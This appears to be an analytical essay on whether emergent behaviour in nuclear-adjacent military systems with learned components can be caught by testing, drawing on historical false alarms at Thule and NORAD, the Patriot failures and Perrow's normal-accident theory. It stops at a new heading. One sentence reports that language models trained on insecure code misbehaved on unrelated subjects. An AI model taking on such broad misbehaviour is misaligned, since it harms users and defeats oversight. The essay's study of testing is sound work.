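# Can emergent behaviour in military systems with learned components be found by testing before deployment?

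## What are emergent properties, and which military systems are close to nuclear weapons?

An emergent property is a property or behaviour of a whole system that its parts do not show when examined separately. A traffic jam is an example, because no single car contains one. Engineers worry about emergent properties because they mostly build and check large systems part by part, so they can miss behaviour that appears only in the whole. Large military systems join satellites, radars, software, radio links and human crews, and national leaders rely on some of them to learn whether a nuclear attack is under way. Armed forces are now adding parts to these systems whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules.

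In an invented example, a navy builds an unmanned patrol boat that is instructed to hold position and, if an unknown vessel approaches, to move closer and identify it. Testers try the boat against a trawler and a cargo ship, and it works as intended. A rival navy builds nearly the same boat. When the two meet, each moves closer because the other is approaching, and they charge at each other. Neither boat has a fault, and the charge is a property of the pair.

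### Three things that people call emergence

The patrol boats show an unplanned interaction, in which parts that work alone combine into something no designer intended. Something similar happened in November 1979. *Cold war lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems* (Borrie, 2019) recounts how a war-exercise tape, mistakenly loaded onto a computer at the North American air-defence command, fed an imaginary nuclear attack into the real warning system.

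Emergence can also mean the collective behaviour of many similar parts, such as a flock of birds or a swarm of drones. Designers build swarms to get this behaviour, but the same mechanism can produce collective behaviour that nobody wants. *The state of artificial intelligence* (Scheftelowitsch, 2019) gives the example of flash crashes on financial markets, in which sales by trading algorithms provoke further sales in a self-reinforcing loop. Because collective behaviour depends on the number of parts, a test with ten drones may reveal little about how a thousand would behave.

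In machine learning, "emergent" often describes traits that training produces without anyone specifying them. Researchers have trained language models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. The "parts" here are the numerical settings inside one neural network, so a tester can find the trait by testing that component alone, provided that somebody thinks to look for it.

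Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes emergence in AI as novel and unpredictable outcomes from the interaction of relatively simple components. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and his usage is common. But defining emergent behaviour as unpredictable assumes that nobody can foresee it, which is the point in dispute. The definition is better without "unpredictable". The patrol boats' charge, for example, is emergent, yet anyone who sketches the two boats on paper can predict it.

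### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the most useful account for engineers in *Weak Emergence* (1997). On his definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules that govern the parts, together with the external conditions, but only by simulation. Write s(t) for the state of the system at step t, e(t) for what the outside world does to it at that step, and f for the rules. Then

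s(t+1) = f(s(t), e(t)).

Mathematics offers a shortcut for predicting some systems. For example, one can calculate roughly where a cannonball will land without tracing every metre of its flight. A weakly emergent state has no such shortcut, so finding s(1000) requires working through the steps in between.

The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. That is the whole of f. Yet one starting pattern of only five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes, and people learned this by running it. (Philosophers also discuss strong emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole does not follow from the parts even in principle. Nothing about radars or software requires it.)

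Weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts, so a test that runs the system faithfully under the right conditions will show it. But each run covers only one starting state and one sequence of outside events, e(t). For a military system, e(t) includes weather, jamming, tired operators and an opponent with every reason to hide what he will do. The trawler and the cargo ship were good tests of the patrol boat, but they supplied the wrong sequence of events.

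### Learned components

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a classifier for satellite photographs, for instance, developers collect many pictures with labels such as "missile launcher" and "lorry", and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers. According to Avin and Amadae's *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), developers can specify and inspect the learning algorithm, but often cannot scrutinise the learned behaviour as closely as they could a set of rules.

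Cold War nuclear systems already used rule-based AI to plan the logistics of launch orders and to guide missiles, according to Saltini (2025) in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network think tank. She sharply distinguishes those systems from deep learning, which carries different risks.

Martin Hagström (2019), in *Military applications of machine learning and autonomous systems*, argues that explicit modelling has worked better than learning where engineers have good equations, as they do for the aerodynamic forces on an aircraft. Learning is the better choice where there is plenty of data and no concise formula, as in recognising targets in images. If he is right, learned components will appear first where people now interpret images and signals. In nuclear systems, that means warning and intelligence,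 well before launch controls.

### NC3 and its neighbours

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment used to warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. According to Shanahan, US doctrine separates the president's exercise of authority (NC2) from the means of exercising it (NC3). The authority covers five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once there is a decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

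A nuclear-adjacent system, such as missile defence or intelligence analysis, lies outside the launch chain, but its output can still affect a nuclear decision. Some writers count early warning as part of NC3, while others treat a warning sensor as nuclear-adjacent. For testing, what matters is whether a system's output can reach a nuclear decision, whatever its official label.

Systems close to nuclear weapons matter mainly because they share equipment with the nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the risky uses of military AI into three areas, which are NC3 itself, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and everything non-nuclear. The paper concentrates on the non-nuclear area because conventional and nuclear capabilities are often entangled. US early-warning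 satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and they can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. Saltini also holds that adjacent systems can affect escalation even if no state puts any AI into NC3. Avin and Amadae point out that entangled systems often do not count as nuclear and so get less security scrutiny, even though they are more likely to use machine learning.

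An adjacent system can also cause trouble while working exactly as specified. SIPRI argues that if AI makes one state much better at finding mobile launchers and submarines, its opponent may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. No test of the surveillance system alone would show this, because the effect depends partly on what the opponent believes.

The case rests on reasoning about how the systems connect, not on a record of accidents with learned components. Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to trace how one compromised peripheral system would lead to an unauthorised launch. It is more plausible that a leader with full authority would make a bad decision based on wrong information.

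### From sensor to national leader

Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and software has to distinguish it from other sources, such as the sunlight on clouds that a Soviet system mistook for missiles in 1983. The US systems that do this today are semi-automated, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). A learned classifier could be used for this step. Saltini expects states to see value in AI that checks possible launches before anyone informs the leadership, and perhaps distinguishes between types of attack.

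Analysts then compare the warning with everything else they have, including photographs of missile bases, intercepted signals and reports of troop movements. Vision models can mark vehicles in the photographs, and language models can summarise the reports, so an analyst may receive a paragraph instead of a stack of documents.

The combined picture then reaches the commander through a decision-support system. SIPRI distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend a course of action. Even a system that only describes can push a commander towards escalation through its layout and wording. SIPRI trusts prediction where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but trusts it much less where the system has to infer an adversary's intentions, which are usually what the commander most wants to know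 in a crisis.

The national leader is the last link in the chain, and may have days or weeks to decide, or only minutes if the plan is to launch before enemy warheads land. This link doesn't need a learned component, but several may already have shaped the briefing, and Shanahan warns that the people in the room may not know it.

Borrie compares the arrangement to a dumb-bell, in which the weights are detection and the response after a decision, and the bar between them is human assessment. Detection and response have been heavily automated for decades. He worries that algorithms will reduce the human assessment between them, and advises that it should never be removed entirely.

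### Stages of testing

A component test checks one part on its own, such as the patrol boat's camera or the classifier behind it. An integration test checks whether parts work together, so the camera, classifier, engine and radio all run in one hull. These two terms describe how much of the system is being tested, while developmental and operational tests differ in their purpose. In a developmental test, engineers check whether the system meets its specification, for example whether the boat closes on an unknown vessel within the required time. In an operational test, typical users try to do their real job with the system in realistic conditions. After fielding, when the system enters service with the forces that will use it, monitoring continues for as long as they keep it.

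Component tests cannot reveal the charge, and integration and developmental tests will not unless the specification includes an opposing boat. An operational test could reveal it if the team playing the enemy had something like the rival's boat, but otherwise the two navies would first see it in the strait.

The stages also fit some systems badly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices across component testing, integration testing and monitoring after deployment. It covers agentic systems, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own information sources and tools. Once deployed, such a system may choose a source it never used in testing, so the fielded configuration differs from the tested one even though nobody changed anything. The paper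 adds that some behaviours arise only when the parts are combined and are hard to attribute to any one part.

### What is in use or planned in late 2026

That study's opening example comes from a real programme, Agent Network. The US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, says the project is meant to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning through execution.

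The official release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, and the department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding. Its partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The release does not mention nuclear forces, but the Pacific and European commands face China, North Korea and Russia, so a tool that shapes their commanders' picture of a crisis is very likely nuclear-adjacent.

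Agent Network builds on work by the company Palantir that also underpins the Maven Smart System. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven has over 50,000 users and gives everyone from forward operators to the president a shared view. If so, one platform already covers nearly the whole chain from sensor to leader. He also credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, a campaign that drew Iranian retaliation. Stanley runs the office responsible for both platforms and was arguing for scaling them up, so his account is better evidence of how widely they are used than of how well they work. He also reported that the department has deployed more than 60,000 AI agents and is testing Swarm Forge, a semi-autonomous swarm programme.

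There is little public information about AI in systems closer to the weapons. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, data now spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (August 2026). The interface is only planned, and it is for maintenance rather than launch. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. Yet he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, telling senators that his command will use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The two statements are compatible only if decision support doesn't count as part of NC3, which is a fine distinction.

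Governments classify most information about NC3, as Saltini notes, and what they release allows only an approximate picture. Outsiders cannot tell whether a learned component already helps to process missile warnings anywhere, though Borrie thought in 2019 that it would be surprising if none did. In its release on Agent Network, the Department of War did not name the systems that the agents scan or the tests that they must pass.

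### The strong claim and the weak claim

Sceptics of testing may claim that nobody can find dangerous emergent behaviour before operation, or make the weaker claim that testers will always miss some of it. The two claims are easy to confuse.

If the strong claim is true, testing for emergent behaviour is wasted effort, and the only protection is to keep learned components away from anything that can influence a nuclear decision. If only the weak claim is true, testing is very valuable, but someone has to plan for what it misses. Finding one dangerous emergent behaviour in a simulator refutes the strong claim as a general rule, although a narrower version might still hold for behaviour that only a real war triggers. The weak claim is harder to refute but, on its own, less informative, because tests of bridges and airliners miss things too. It is more useful to know how much testing misses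 and how serious the misses are.

Hagström's chapter looks like an early statement of the problem. Hagström, deputy research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, wrote it for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the 2019 SIPRI volume that also contains the chapters by Borrie and Scheftelowitsch. He says that every autonomous system has a design space, the mathematical model of the world that it is built to act in, and that its behaviour is unpredictable outside that space. He adds that "black box" systems made by machine learning are hard to verify. For a new weapon there may be no recorded data to learn from, and simulated data is limited by the simulation model that produces it.

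This difficulty is serious but not quite the one at issue, because Hagström is concerned with one system that meets unfamiliar conditions, not with several that combine. He also never uses the word "emergent". A year earlier, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had predicted in *Technology Roulette* that complex, opaque and interactive technologies would produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Scheftelowitsch does discuss the combining of systems in his chapter, and warns that other agents with their own goals can change how an environment works, with potentially catastrophic results. His remedy is to enlarge the model to include them, which would take much more computation. He calls none of the problems unsolvable by itself, so his position falls well short of the strong claim.

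Shanahan comes closer to the strong claim. He writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, so exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. This supports only the weak claim. To support the strong one, he would also have to show that the dangerous behaviour appears only when the whole enterprise is running in a real crisis, and never in a smaller system that testers could assemble. The patrol boats' behaviour, by contrast, appeared in a system of only two boats.

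## Which failures of warning and air-defence systems appeared only in operation?

The patrol-boat example is invented, but real warning and air-defence systems have also passed their tests and then failed in service. Public records of five cases between 1960 and 2003 are detailed enough to examine whether a test that was practical at the time would have found the problem beforehand.

### Thule, October 1960

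In 1960 the United States was bringing into service the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising Moon on 5 October. Its signals indicated to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, with 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way.

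A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, while the echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away comes back in less than three hundredths of a second. If a radar sends pulses in quick succession and times each echo from the latest pulse, it will calculate far too short a distance to the Moon. This explanation fits the repair reported by Scripps News, in which engineers programmed the radar to change frequency faster than a pulse could travel to the Moon and back. That would let the receiver reject the late echo.

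Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radars met every specification, but according to Scripps News, the designers hadn't thought about how the system would interpret echoes from the Moon. They had some reason to consider these echoes. An assessment of missile defence by the Pentagon's research directorate, DDRE (1961), notes that a radar echo from the Moon had been remarkable only a few years earlier, but more powerful transmitters had since made such echoes common and strong.

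NORAD followed its procedure and telephoned Greenland. *Time* describes a frantic night, with bombers waiting on the runways and the radar's project manager woken to hear a description of the signals. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives a more sober account in which people quickly understood that the report was false.

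A feasible test would have found this fault. The Air Force could have run the radar at full power for a few weeks, with its computers on and the line to NORAD disconnected, and the Moon would have passed through the beam many times. The testers would not have needed to think of the Moon beforehand. The 99.9 per cent figure, however it was calculated, was no safeguard because the designers had left the true explanation out of the calculation.

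### NORAD, November 1979

By the late 1970s NORAD processed its warnings on the 427M computer system. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined it in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The system had 84 computers and over ten million software instructions, and it was five years behind schedule. Engineers were still developing and testing its software on the machines that handled live warnings. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

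On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Borrie writes that somebody loaded the wrong tape, which is also what the Pentagon told the press at the time. The Archive calls that account a distortion, because the test was meant to be running and its data crossed into the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later conceded that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated".

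During NORAD's false alarm of 9 November 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Carter how officers had caught the error. His memo is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House covering note. Some satellites and radars sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, while radars in good working order detected none. Brown put the final judgement at under six minutes after the first alarm, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

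Brown also assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) record that less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. On 5 March the computer of a new radar that was not yet in service reported a simulated target to NORAD as real. On 6 March a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia caused test data to be sent out as real. In the second case the organisers had notified everybody 72 hours earlier and kept a voice line open. These new precautions did not prevent the leak, but they let the participants recognise the error at once.

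GAO rightly judged that the November failure was preventable. The remedy was not more testing but a separate test centre, a working equivalent of the 427M system that cost $16 million. Until the centre existed, every additional test on the live machines gave the fault another chance to occur. Feeding harmless, marked data through the test software and watching for it on the live displays probably would not have triggered the fault, since investigators who already knew what had happened still couldn't reproduce it.

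### NORAD, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. In their investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the machine that composed the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

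The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a reserve command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, and nobody raised an alert. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

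Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post was seeing something different. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers, according to Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). This helped NORAD judge that there was no attack, but it also prevented NORAD from seeing what it was sending to everyone else.

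Even so, the incident lasted 33 minutes. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, pieced together the timeline for his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). He cannot see why the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a conference of senior commanders about ten minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. That step caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The senators describe the conference as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds that description far too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists over their own judgement.

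The search for the fault then set off another alert. *3/6 June False Indications*, Captain Victor Budura's talking paper for NORAD, lists two steps: NORAD put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the error, and installed a software trap to catch it. On 6 June the error recurred, the trap did not catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The engineers were searching on the live warning system because the separate test centre did not open until that September.

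The diagnosis of a faulty chip is probably right but incomplete. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Podvig notes that random 2s also don't explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the six displayed on 6 June.

No test could have predicted which NORAD chip would fail, or when. But a tester could have found out what a bad chip could do just by changing a digit in an outgoing message and seeing whether anything stopped it, a method called fault injection. Before June 1980, nothing would have stopped the altered message. GAO blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing messages, and the repairs were ordinary. NORAD added a program that compared each message sent with the data behind it, gave its own command post a display of outgoing messages, and changed the line check to a format with no missile count.

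Better records would have helped too. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of these events before June 1980.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the alerts were. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States came close to nuclear war, and point to the many steps between starting an engine and ordering an attack. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's summary of that testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, adds that the false events had not stopped.

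### Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991

NORAD's computers showed missiles that did not exist. On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile and did not fire at it. The Scud hit a US Army barracks there and killed 28 Americans.

The cause was a rounding error, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces in detail. The Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 1/10. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

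1/10 = 0.000110011001100… in binary.

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the string short. GAO gives the total error but not the error per tick. If one bit holds the sign and 23 places remain after the point, the lost part is 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. After 100 hours the clock has counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, so the error is

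3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds,

which agrees with GAO's figure of 0.3433.

A timing error of a third of a second matters because of how the Patriot tracked its targets. Once the radar had detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated a small region of sky where the missile should appear next, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. A timing error shifted the range gate away from the missile by a distance proportional to the missile's speed. GAO's figures for the shift imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

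| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot lost its target once the window had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times that far.

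The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf, batteries ran in one place for days to guard airfields and ports against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Testers use the term "operational profile" for the situations a system meets in service and how often each occurs. The Patriot's clock arithmetic still reflected its European operational profile when it was used in the Gulf.

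On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli practice was untypical and never calculated when the Patriot would stop working, although the calculation was simple because the shift grows linearly (20 per cent in 8 hours is 50 per cent in 20). They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

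The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had recorders available but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

This is the clearest of the five cases. Anyone who had left a Patriot running for a day and measured the position of the window would have found the error, and a programmer could have found it on paper. The Army ran an endurance test after the war, but the testers would have thought of it beforehand only if someone had told them that a mobile system would stay in one place for a week.

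### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot targeted friendly aircraft in three incidents described in *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* about software and military accidents. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. No one was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. These incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

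Several faults combined, including one in the system for identifying friendly aircraft. These aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, so that a battery can tell them from enemies. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that this system had worked poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board said it "remains puzzled" why nobody had produced a robust repair. Pilots also knew of the problem, because Patriot radars locked on to them so often that they were afraid to fly in airspace the batteries covered.

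The software's classification rules were another weakness. They could label an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. That mistake is especially dangerous because it leads the crew to believe they are the target. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

The third fault involved more than one battery. When Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic-missile track. *Machine Failing* links these "ghost tracks" to the loss of the F/A-18C, but not to the other two incidents. Of all the faults in the five cases, this one most resembles the patrol-boat example, because a test of one battery could not reveal it. The article accepts that developers would have had difficulty finding it. A trial with several batteries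 at wartime spacing and friendly aircraft flying among them might have revealed it, but somebody would first have had to foresee how close together the Army would place its batteries.

That left the Patriot's crews to catch the errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied the system's operators for more than 35 years. In his account, the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, didn't get users' assessment of the design until it was nearly complete, when changing it was too expensive. The automatic modes were unreliable in unusual situations and depended on people to step in, but nobody checked whether people could do that until the end of development. After the shootdowns, Hawley's laboratory set out to study how alert the crews had been, and concluded by warning against putting too much of the blame on them.

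Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts, is a natural explanation here, but the evidence available to the crews matters as much. NORAD's officers could check a false display against satellite and radar data that reached them by another route. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide and an identification system that often failed, so it had much less reason to overrule the label on the screen.

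*Machine Failing* uses the case to argue that such accidents begin in the way armed forces buy software, long before anyone operates it. Whether the accidents can be avoided at all is a separate dispute. Neither argument affects the finding that exercises revealed the identification system's fault before the war and that the Army went to war with the fault still present.

### What the cases can show about deep learning

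None of these systems used deep learning. GAO's staff could read the Patriot's machine instructions, find the ones that lost precision and check the Army's correction by redoing the calculation. A neural network usually has no single instruction that causes an error and can be corrected. The five cases therefore cannot show how often a learned component would fail, or how quickly engineers could repair it.

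These cases are more useful as evidence about what surrounds a component. The Patriot ran for longer than anyone had planned, the simulated attack shared a computer with the real warnings, and the line check looked like an attack warning. A neural network in the same position would have had all of these problems. It might have done better at Thule, because a classifier trained on several weeks of echoes recorded there would have had the Moon among its examples. But someone would first have had to record those echoes and label them correctly, which would itself have exposed the fault.

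In 1980 officers gave some weight to a display of more or less random numbers, although their sensors showed no attack. Podvig asks what they would have done with an assessment written by a sophisticated AI if NORAD itself did not know how the system had produced it. Two of the three signs that the 1980 alarm was false were crude. The numbers made no sense, and the command posts disagreed. A learned system could produce a false picture that is coherent, and if every post looks at the same platform, as Stanley says of Maven, the posts will also agree. The only remaining check would be the direct link to the sensors, provided that no learned component has processed that data as well.

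Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for almost 40 years, credits very conservative engineering with the fact that no false alarm in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has led to a loss. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she would prohibit AI in NC3 because nobody can yet give adequate assurance that it is safe. The NORAD cases support her view of conservative engineering, since simple, separate paths from the sensors were the main means of exposing the false attacks. They do not settle whether AI should be prohibited, because the alerts of 1980 were caused by a cheap chip and a badly chosen message format, without any AI.

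The five cases also provide no estimate of how much testing misses overall. They are well known because something went wrong in public, whereas a fault that testers find and repair before fielding rarely makes the news. The cases can still show what kinds of fault got through testing and whether a feasible test would have caught them. The table lists faults rather than incidents because the June 1980 and 2003 cases each involved faults of both kinds.

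| Fault | Would better testing have found it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960: the radar reported the Moon as an attack | Yes | A few weeks of trial running would have included the Moon |
| NORAD, 1980: nothing checked the missile count in outgoing messages | Yes | Changing one digit on purpose would have shown it |
| Patriot, 1991: the clock error grew with running time | Yes | A run of 24 hours, or a calculation on paper, would have shown it |
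| Patriot, 2003: friendly aircraft were not reliably identified | Yes, and exercises did find it | The Army fielded the system without a robust repair |
| NORAD, 1979: test data crossed into the live display | Probably not | Investigators could not reproduce it; separate computers were the remedy |
| NORAD, 1980: the chip failed intermittently | Probably not | It would not fail again even when engineers suspected it |
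| Patriot, 2003: neighbouring radars created ghost tracks | Probably not | It took several batteries close together, following the same aircraft |

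## Are accidents in complex systems unavoidable?

Testing would probably have missed three of the seven faults behind those failures. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had a general explanation for why some faults get through however hard people try. He began work on it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Most later writers on the subject, including those writing about AI, have started from his theory or argued against it.

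### Perrow's argument

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one process to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later process can disrupt the earlier one.

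Perrow's second property is tight coupling, in which one part's failure spreads to others faster than anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can replace an absent teacher and people can fix most mistakes later. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) charts systems by both properties and places military early warning with nuclear plants, among the systems that are complex and tightly coupled.

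The argument starts from the premise that anything in a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Engineers add alarms and backups against the failures they can foresee, but occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and get past these safeguards. The operators don't understand what is happening, because their instruments show the effects of a combination they have never met. They would have time to work it out if the system were loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before they can.

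At Three Mile Island, four failures combined, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Pressure fell in the reactor core but rose in another part of the system, and the operators feared that this part would fill completely. They cut back the emergency cooling water, as Perrow says they had been trained to do, and over half the core melted.

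One of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow thought this was no coincidence, because a safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. A system of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 84 computers in NORAD's warning system form 3,486 pairs and 95,284 groups of three. An 85th computer, added purely for safety, would create 84 new pairs and 3,486 new groups of three. Most of these combinations would be harmless, but testers would have to find the harmful ones.

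### What exactly is inevitable?

Perrow's claim is about the long run. Suppose that a certain kind of plant has probability p of such an accident in any year. Over N years of operation, added up across all the plants, the probability of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p, the chance of an accident at any one plant in any one year, is one in a thousand. If 70 plants run for 40 years, N is 2,800 and the chance of at least one accident is about 94 per cent. The same formula would apply to dams, but Perrow's main claim is that in complex, tightly coupled systems nobody can get p low enough just by trying harder. He concluded that society should redesign the most dangerous of these systems or give them up.

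Even if accidents in a complex system are unavoidable, people may still be able to find a particular one in advance. Perrow blurred this distinction in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) by calling normal accidents "unanticipated" and saying that they cannot be prevented. But the same article reports that Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described the Three Mile Island sequence in a memo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the memo by November 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer received it eleven months before the accident. Two months before the accident, the manufacturer replied that it had already considered these matters. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had also made the same mistake in 1977, but avoided serious consequences because the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity.

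Perrow answers that such a warning stands out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the commission about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable way of analysing them. This is a good answer, but Perrow concedes a lot by giving it, because someone did find the dangerous interaction on paper, and the difficulty was picking it out from thousands of other warnings.

If Perrow is right, testing before deployment will find many dangerous interactions but never all of them, and people will ignore some of those it does find. Long, accident-free records from many complex and tightly coupled systems would be evidence against his theory. But critics would have to classify the systems before looking at their accident records, because nothing could refute the theory if a system counted as loosely coupled only because it turned out to be safe.

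The theory also covers fewer disasters than people often suppose. Perrow excluded the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

### Aircraft carriers

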